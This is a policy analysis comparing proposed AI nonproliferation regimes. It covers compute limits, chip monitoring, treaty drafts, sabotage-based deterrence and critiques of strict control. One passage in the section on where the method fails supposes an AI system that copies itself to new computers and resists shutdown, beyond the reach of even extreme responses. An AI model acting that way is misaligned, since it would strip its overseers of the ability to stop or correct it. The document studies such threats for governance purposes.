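If monitoring small clusters stops nine in ten of these groups from running the model unobserved, defenders need to stop only nine in ten of the remaining attacks. For a biological threat, much of that defense might come from screening DNA orders. If such defenses alone could stop 99 attacks in 100, governments would not need to monitor the clusters. Monitoring also becomes less effective over time. If the number of chips needed to run an equally capable model halves every year, a group that needs 16 chips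 now would need only two in three years.

In the last case, a dangerous system takes 10²² FLOP. Eight gaming cards, each a tenth as fast as an H100, could perform that many in a year. If 10 million people have suitable hardware and one in a million would try to cause a catastrophe, there would be about ten attempts. If no defense works, the authorities must stop 99.9 per cent of them to keep the risk to 1 per cent. If they stop 99 per cent, the chance that one gets through is almost 10 per cent. No police force has a record close to that against crimes people can commit at home, so perhaps no regime would be enough in this case unless defenses are very strong.

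These cases can also occur one after another. If the compute requirement starts at 10²⁸ FLOP and keeps falling threefold a year, it reaches 10²² FLOP in 12.6 years, or in five years if it falls 16-fold a year. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) similarly argues that restricting a rival's chips delays the rival but doesn't permanently limit its abilities. Any regime that allows progress to continue therefore needs a plan for what will replace the regime.

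### The cost of too little and too much

A government has to choose a regime without knowing which case applies. Suppose a catastrophe would halve world output for a decade, a loss equal to five years of output even without counting deaths. Suppose also that a strict regime would prevent the catastrophe at a cost of 1 per cent of output a year. A light regime would cost almost nothing and work for four years, as in the first case, but then leave a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe each year.

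| Policy | Expected loss over 3 years | Expected loss over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Strict from the start | 0.03 years of world output | 0.10 |
| Light throughout | 0 | 0.57 |
| Light, then strict after year 4 | 0 | 0.06 |

The strict regime is a waste over three years but well worth its cost over ten. The cheapest policy over ten years is to start with the light regime and tighten it in time, but lobbying, a crisis or a missed warning may keep governments from doing so. If the chance of that is above about 8 per cent, they should start with the strict regime. If the strict regime cost 10 per cent of output a year, it would cost a full year of output over the decade, and the light regime would be better even if nobody ever tightened it.

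*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that an ideal planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to remove existential risk from AI, even if the risk is at the low end of expert estimates. The calculation assumes that this spending eliminates the risk, which no regime can guarantee.

A strict regime can also lead to deaths by delaying superintelligence. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might cure most diseases and aging. If it prevented all these deaths, a year's delay would mean 62 million more deaths. If we simply count lives in a population of 8 billion, that delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.8 percentage points.

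Bostrom's own models consider only the life expectancy of people alive today. In them, the best delay is usually less than ten years, or none if the initial risk is low. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay, and someone who doubts that superintelligence would cure aging has less reason to hurry. A strict regime also sacrifices less life expectancy if it permits specialised medical AI.

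The harm from acting too late may grow faster than the harm from acting too early. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that in closely connected systems, the harm from waiting often multiplies while the harm from acting early only adds up. The number of untracked chips fits this description, since it grows with total production. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any precaution. They add that the harms of premature rules are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Such rules may also favour large companies.

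### Whether controls can be tightened later

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its results are uncertain, it is worth giving something up to keep other options open. *Metis AI* (2026) applies their argument to decisions made by AI systems, and it also applies to nonproliferation. Governments can relax a limit on training next year, but they cannot recall published weights. A surveillance agency may also be hard to abolish, though, so the argument mainly supports measures that governments can easily undo, such as keeping records of chip sales.

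Waiting for a clear warning is risky. Barnett argues that points of no return are not visible and that governments may recognise one only after passing it. Restraint may also become politically harder as people come to depend on AI and its makers gain influence. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an 18-month period of very fast progress. In this model, a 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points if it begins immediately, but does not lower it at all if it begins after the first 13 months.

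Even a pause that starts on time can become unstable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. At the start, the rival would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, which gives the leader time to respond. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years the rival would need less than six months.

In Gan's main example, after 18.9 months the cost of monitoring the rival closely enough exceeds the benefit of cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan presents these numbers as illustrations, but they are still a good reason for governments to develop cheap inspection methods before they need them, and to consider limiting chip production during a pause.

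### How drafters handle the uncertainty

Scher and colleagues set a low limit on training because nobody knows what amount is dangerous and the harm from setting the limit too high would be enormous. They would let governments change the limit after the agreement takes effect, and would phase in the full regime. With similar caution, they plan for a halt of decades, which leaders could shorten if alignment turned out to be easier than expected.

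Even at r = 3, an adjustable limit must fall ninefold in two years just to keep the ability it permits constant. If governments must negotiate each reduction, the limit will probably fall too slowly. An agreement could instead lower it automatically each year unless the members voted to keep it, so that a deadlock would make the regime stricter. That would protect against fast progress but would ban harmless work if progress slowed.

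Sarma and colleagues recommend measures that are useful whether advanced AI arrives soon or late, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test models. For stricter measures, they want signs that would prompt officials to reconsider, such as AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks. They advise against automatic triggers because people dispute the significance of a new ability when it appears. Policy has changed little even though AI has passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable. That record could equally support automatic triggers, since officials who are free to reconsider may also do nothing.

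International law offers some support for acting early. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that, under the Rio Declaration of 1992, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against irreversible damage. Critics of AI regulation argue that the threat is speculative and that regulators should wait until they know more. Waiting makes sense only if regulators will learn what they need to know before the danger arises, and they may not learn the compute requirement in time.

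### Where the method fails

Some parameters may never have reliable values. Nobody can measure how often defenses would fail against a weapon that does not exist, or how many governments would run a secret program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says AI tools for defense can shift the offense-defense balance unpredictably.

Errors in these values multiply. In the first case, the chance of catastrophe was 0.5 per cent. If p and h could each be ten times lower or higher, the true chance could be anywhere from 0.005 to 41 per cent. These calculations can show which value matters most and when a regime would expire, but they cannot show that a regime is sufficient.

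In other cases, the values may be clear but no regime is enough. One such case is a dangerous AI system that can copy itself to new computers and resist shutdown. Barnett cites a RAND study of extreme responses, such as shutting down the internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and notes that even these might fail because some data centers are shielded. Another case is a regime that would work technically but requires inspections that the main powers refuse to accept.

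Governments in that position can accept a higher risk, aim for a shorter period of safety, or use whatever delay they can get to build defenses. Scher and colleagues describe a harder choice that could arise late in a halt. Leaders who suspect a secret project might have to choose between keeping an agreement that may be failing and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

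## What published proposals assume

Published proposals for controlling AI would ban training runs above limits that differ a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The proposals seldom give a value for every threat parameter, but many of their rules make sense only if the parameters fall within a certain range. Setting a fixed compute limit for twenty years, for example, means assuming either that training methods will improve slowly or that a dangerous system needs far more compute than the limit allows.

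### The terms of four treaty proposals

The strictest proposal, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For smaller runs above 10²² FLOP, a developer must let officials review the code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Governments have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. This limit covers memory as well as speed, so it already includes the 1,280-gigabyte cap that Rahman recommends.

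The United States and China would govern the treaty through a council on which each has a veto. The head of its technical staff could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Officials could exempt safe projects such as medical AI and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the treaty. They could respond to a forbidden project with sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt it.

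*A Narrow Path*, written by Andrea Miotti and colleagues for the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would first create national institutions and laws, then international bodies strong enough to survive rivalry between states, and finally a science of controllable AI. The plan would also forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it requires a licence for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more and bans those above 10²⁷ FLOP.

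*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes the same ban and would require developers to report runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more. It would also cap the speed of a running AI system at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about the top speed of 100,000 H100s. The owner of a fast cluster a hundredth of that size would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing.

Below these caps, Aguirre relies on licences and liability. A company that built a highly capable, general and autonomous system would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if the company had not been careless. Executives could face criminal charges in the worst cases. Developers could avoid the stricter liability by showing that their system lacked one of the three properties or was reliably safe.

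The fourth proposal is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, including Koopmanschap. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, it would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP and provide for inspectors, limits on chip production, and chips that need a valid licence to run.

| Proposal | Training ban above | Licences, reports or monitoring from | Limits on hardware or speed |
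|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, licence from 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, extra checks from 10¹⁸ |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None listed | None listed |

These limits do not all count the same computation. Aguirre includes the computation used to prepare training data. For a distilled model, Aguirre also counts the training of the larger model it learned from, which closes a loophole in narrower definitions.

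The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* may matter more than its training ban, and could make the plan much stricter than the ban alone would. If the limit applies to a whole cluster, the largest legal cluster would be about as fast as 10,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilization, it could perform only 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days and would take almost eight years to reach 10²⁷.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

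*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al.) sets no compute limit and relies on a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps by hacking the training run at first and, in the extreme case, by attacking the data center. If the state expects the sabotage to succeed, it has little reason to start the project.

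The name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other. Nuclear retaliation punishes an attack after it happens, but sabotage must stop an AI project before it succeeds, so rivals have to notice the project in time.

A simple model shows how reliable the sabotage must be. Suppose a state gains G if its project succeeds and loses L if rivals stop it, and they stop it with probability s. The state should hold back if

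s × L > (1 − s) × G

If G equals L, rivals need a better than even chance of success. If leaders think superintelligence would bring lasting dominance, they may value G at nine times L, and rivals then need a better than 90 per cent chance. Spreading the project across several sites makes success less likely. If rivals must disable ten sites and have an independent 95 per cent chance at each, they have only about a 60 per cent chance of stopping the whole project.

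Deterrence of this kind therefore assumes that a dangerous project needs large facilities, that only a few states can attempt one, and that progress is slow enough for spies to follow. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, make their data centers more transparent, and build them far from cities. These measures would reduce the risk of war through misunderstanding but would do little about terrorists or a project that needs only 300 chips. Hendrycks and colleagues would instead keep chips and model weights away from terrorists.

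The threat of sabotage also does not prevent accidents. Two states might tolerate each other's gradual progress because neither seems about to win, and one of them might then build a system it cannot control.

A treaty would also need some threat behind it. Scher and colleagues argue that gathering chips in known facilities makes the chips easier to disable, which strengthens deterrence. They do not require these facilities to be far from cities, because they think governments could probably shut one down without much collateral damage. Their treaty and the strategy of mutual sabotage could therefore work together, since the treaty would give states agreed limits and the threat of sabotage would be one way to enforce them.

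### Working out the hidden values

The length of time a limit must last reveals a good deal about its drafters' assumptions. If better methods cut the compute requirement by a factor r each year, a limit of X FLOP that officials never lower holds for T years only against systems that today need more than

X × rᵀ FLOP

For a limit of 10²⁷ over 20 years, this comes to 3.5 × 10³⁶ FLOP at r = 3, which exceeds even Barnett and Besiroglu's loose upper bound of 10³⁵. At r = 1.26, it is only 10²⁹. *A Narrow Path* therefore makes sense only if governments keep lowering its limit or if its other rules slow research drastically. A reader of its authors' summary made the related objection that governments cannot easily prevent better algorithms by monitoring large data centers.

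Scher and colleagues explicitly assume r = 3 with occasional jumps, and propose restricting research for that reason. Aguirre cites a 2.5-fold yearly fall for image recognition and concedes that a fixed limit would not be useful for very long if the most capable systems improved as fast. Aguirre therefore proposes an international agency that could lower the limit.

In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, neither Aguirre's proposal nor the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues includes a method for finding hidden facilities. The omission is understandable in Aguirre's case, because reaching his limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 79,000 H100s running for a year, although a state might manage to hide that many. Al Ramiah and colleagues set their limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take only about 790 H100s, and satellites would probably miss a facility that small. Their plan therefore seems to assume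 that few chips are outside official control, even though a small number would be enough to exceed its limit.

People who put resilience first, such as Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor, propose no ban on training, because they expect that defenders can prepare for most kinds of misuse.

The table summarises the values. Plain text marks what the authors state, and italics mark what their rules imply.

| Proposal | Compute a dangerous system needs | Pace of progress | Hidden or scattered chips | Main danger | Strength of defenses |
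|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Unknown; probably more than 10²⁴ FLOP with 2025 methods | 3-fold a year, with jumps | A serious risk; 16 per owner is tolerable | Misaligned superintelligence, whoever builds it | Too weak against some new technologies |
| *A Narrow Path* | *More than 10²⁷ FLOP* | *Slow, or offset by lower limits* | *Large hidden sites are the concern* | Superintelligence that nobody controls | *Too weak to rely on* |
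| Aguirre | Unknown; AGI may need less than 10²⁷ FLOP | Perhaps 2.5-fold a year | *A minor problem at first* | Uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence | *Adequate for limited AI tools only* |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | *More than 10²⁵ FLOP* | *Unclear* | *A minor problem* | *Very large training runs* | *Too weak to rely on* |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | *Enough to need large data centers* | *Slow enough for rivals to notice* | *Minor among states, serious with terrorists* | States seeking dominance, terrorists, loss of control | *Too weak against terrorists with advanced AI* |
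| Resilience first | An amount that soon becomes affordable | Fast | *Impossible to eliminate* | Misuse | Able to keep up, given time |

The italic entries are inferences, some weaker than others. A drafter may leave out a measure because another agreement would cover it, or choose a high limit because governments would reject a lower one.

### Why the limits are a thousand times apart

Nobody knows where danger begins, so Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. They expected models below it to be safe with the methods of 2025, and they left a margin for better methods. They acknowledge that 50 to 100 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025. Arms control has also set limits below what states already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

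Aguirre set the training cap at 10²⁷ FLOP partly because no developer had trained a system that large by March 2025. The cap is meant only to stop a runaway to superintelligence. Aguirre doubts that a cap would prevent a dangerous AGI unless it were quite low, and leaves that danger to licences and liability. A system trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore be under the cap but might still need official approval, depending on its capabilities.

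Much of the thousandfold gap thus comes from whether a proposal relies on its limit alone or includes other safeguards, which allow a higher limit. Differing willingness to take risks explains some of the rest. Scher and colleagues note that other industries adopt strict safety measures against dangers hundreds of times less likely than a 10 per cent chance of extinction. By that standard, the acceptable risk, ε, should be well below 1 per cent.

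A proposed limit also depends on whether its drafters plan to change it. Two drafters who both believe that a dangerous system now needs 10²⁷ FLOP could propose limits that differ by a factor of 1,000. One who wants a fixed limit to last 6.3 years at r = 3 would have to choose 10²⁴ FLOP, while one who plans to lower the limit every year could start at 10²⁷.

The higher limit has also become more restrictive over time. In March 2025, developers could have accepted a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP without giving up any existing system. By the rough estimate given earlier, GPT-6 Astra used between about 0.65 and 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the largest developers have now reached or nearly reached the limit, and adopting it in 2026 would force them to stop scaling.

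### Laws in force and calls to slow down

Existing laws mostly require developers to report and manage risks. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety plan and tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Illinois uses revenue to decide which developers to cover.

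These laws assume that the dangerous developers are companies that governments can identify, that most of these companies will obey, and that officials can correct mistakes after an incident. None of the laws controls who owns chips. California counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. That threshold is far below the collapse of civilization, so the law can be useful even if nobody builds a superintelligence.

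The penalties also suggest that legislators had fairly careful companies in mind. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation. If officials caught one violation in five, a company would expect to profit from any violation that saved it more than $200,000. The European Union can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. A fine of that size is a deterrent to a company seeking profit, but not to a state or a terrorist.

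Revenue is a convenient test because officials can read it from a company's accounts, and it doesn't become outdated when training methods improve. But a start-up can raise billions of dollars before it sells anything, and a government laboratory has no sales. A law based on revenue works only if the companies that earn the most also build the most dangerous systems.

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. The statement, which Scher and colleagues cite, is compatible with a limit of either 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP. It assumes that scientists could establish that a superintelligence would be safe before anyone built one.

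The September 2026 calls by Anthropic's executives and Sam Altman for slower development assume that a few companies set the pace, that each would slow down if its rivals did, and that the leaders are far enough ahead for a slower pace to be useful. If only American companies took part, Scher and colleagues' estimate suggests that a Chinese company would catch up after about six months. A slowdown at the frontier would also do nothing about dangerous models that people can already download.

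### Where facts explain the disagreement

Some people think disputes about regimes are really disputes about the threat parameters. If so, two drafters who agreed on the parameters would propose similar rules.

The claim fits Scher and colleagues and Aguirre quite well. Both want to prevent superintelligence, start from an agreement between the United States and China, permit specialised AI, and let officials change the compute limit. If Aguirre came to believe that 10²⁵ FLOP was enough for superintelligence, the agency in Aguirre's plan could lower the cap to that level. A violator with 790 H100s could then exceed the cap in a year while staying below the 10¹⁸ FLOP/s threshold for extra checks. Officials would have to check smaller clusters and search for old chips, and the plan would resemble the draft treaty.

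Scher and colleagues would have little reason to limit owners to 16 chips or to restrict research if no system below 10²⁸ FLOP could be dangerous and methods had stopped improving.

The two proposals also disagree about enforcement tools. Aguirre believes today's AI chips already have the security features needed for a first version of remote control, so officials would not need access to a company's data or models. Scher and colleagues think owners could probably bypass such controls on current chips. They want on-site inspectors at first and cite an estimate that secure remote methods would take two to five years to develop. Evidence could settle this dispute, which is about how well the controls work rather than how dangerous AI is.

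*A Narrow Path* is a clear counterexample to the claim. It has the same ban at 10²⁷ FLOP as Aguirre's plan but would put all frontier AI development under a single international organisation, while Aguirre would let companies continue under licences and liability. Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, but expects it to take even more political will and coordination than his own plan. The two proposals therefore differ mainly in what their authors think governments might accept.

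### Benefits, trust and political feasibility

People who agree about every danger may still disagree about how much society would give up under a regime. Aguirre argues that society would lose "surprisingly little" without superintelligence, because doctors and scientists could use powerful but limited tools instead. Some cures would take longer, which Aguirre calls a real loss. Someone with a fatal illness might reject a delay that a healthy young person would accept, even if both are right about compute and algorithms.

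Trust in governments matters just as much. Scher and colleagues do not expect the United States and China to trust each other, so under their proposal each would carry out its own inspections. A plan that relies on independent national regulators has a problem in China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party. Independence may not be essential, though, since China's nuclear regulators work within the same political system and still admit international inspectors. People who distrust all governments will care less about how the inspections work than about who could abuse the powers behind them.

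Political feasibility can also change which regime is best to campaign for. Suppose a strict regime would cut the risk of catastrophe by 80 per cent but has a 5 per cent chance of adoption, while a mild one would cut it by 20 per cent but has a 50 per cent chance. On average, campaigning for the strict regime reduces the risk by 4 per cent and campaigning for the mild one by 10 per cent. Someone who expects a future accident to change public opinion might reasonably put the strict regime's chances much higher.

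Recent experience gives some reason for pessimism. Pistillo and colleagues recount that California's governor vetoed an earlier AI bill in 2024. Aguirre considers that bill's requirements light and says most AI companies opposed it, publicly or privately. Scher and colleagues acknowledge there is no political will for their treaty yet. They suggest starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures, which governments could adopt now, and building up to the full agreement.

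### The charge of authoritarianism

Critics call strict regimes authoritarian, and the gradual fall in the compute needed to train a dangerous model gives these critics a strong argument. Officials who must catch ever smaller training runs need authority over more people each year. They would also hold much of the secret evidence about whether the danger was real. A government could therefore justify each new power by citing a threat that the public could not check, and this might continue for decades.

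Restrictions on research add to the concern, because they limit what people may say as well as what they may build. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to fund, teach or publish prohibited research, and an international body could change what is prohibited. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the American rule that certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979, officials tried to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech.

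The draft would also treat citizens and governments differently. Inspectors might have less access to military and intelligence data centers, while a university with 17 H100s would have to put them in a monitored facility. The two governments with vetoes would strongly influence what everyone else could build. Critics think a regime meant to keep a dangerous technology from everyone could leave it to the most powerful states.

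Scher and colleagues concede that officials could abuse centralised chips, monitored training runs and lists of researchers. They propose shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency, and note that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict some publications. They mainly reply that the default path concentrates power more, because the few people in control of an aligned superintelligence would face little public oversight. They argue that a halt would give society time to create institutions to govern it.

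A calculation with invented numbers shows why this reply matters. Suppose a regime cuts the risk of extinction from 5 to 1 per cent but raises the risk of permanent dictatorship from 2 to 7 per cent. If the two outcomes are equally bad and cannot both happen, the total risk rises from 7 to 8 per cent, and the critics are right. But if the risk of dictatorship without the regime is 10 per cent instead of 2, the total falls from 15 to 8 per cent, and the regime is safer.

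The reply that an unregulated race would concentrate power more than a halt is most persuasive to people who expect developers to solve alignment soon, because nobody could rule through a superintelligence that nobody controlled. Scher and colleagues themselves think developers are not on track to solve it. Critics who doubt that superintelligence is possible soon have less reason to accept the reply, because they don't expect the default path to concentrate power in this way. Even if the reply is correct, a milder regime might concentrate power less than either a halt or a race.
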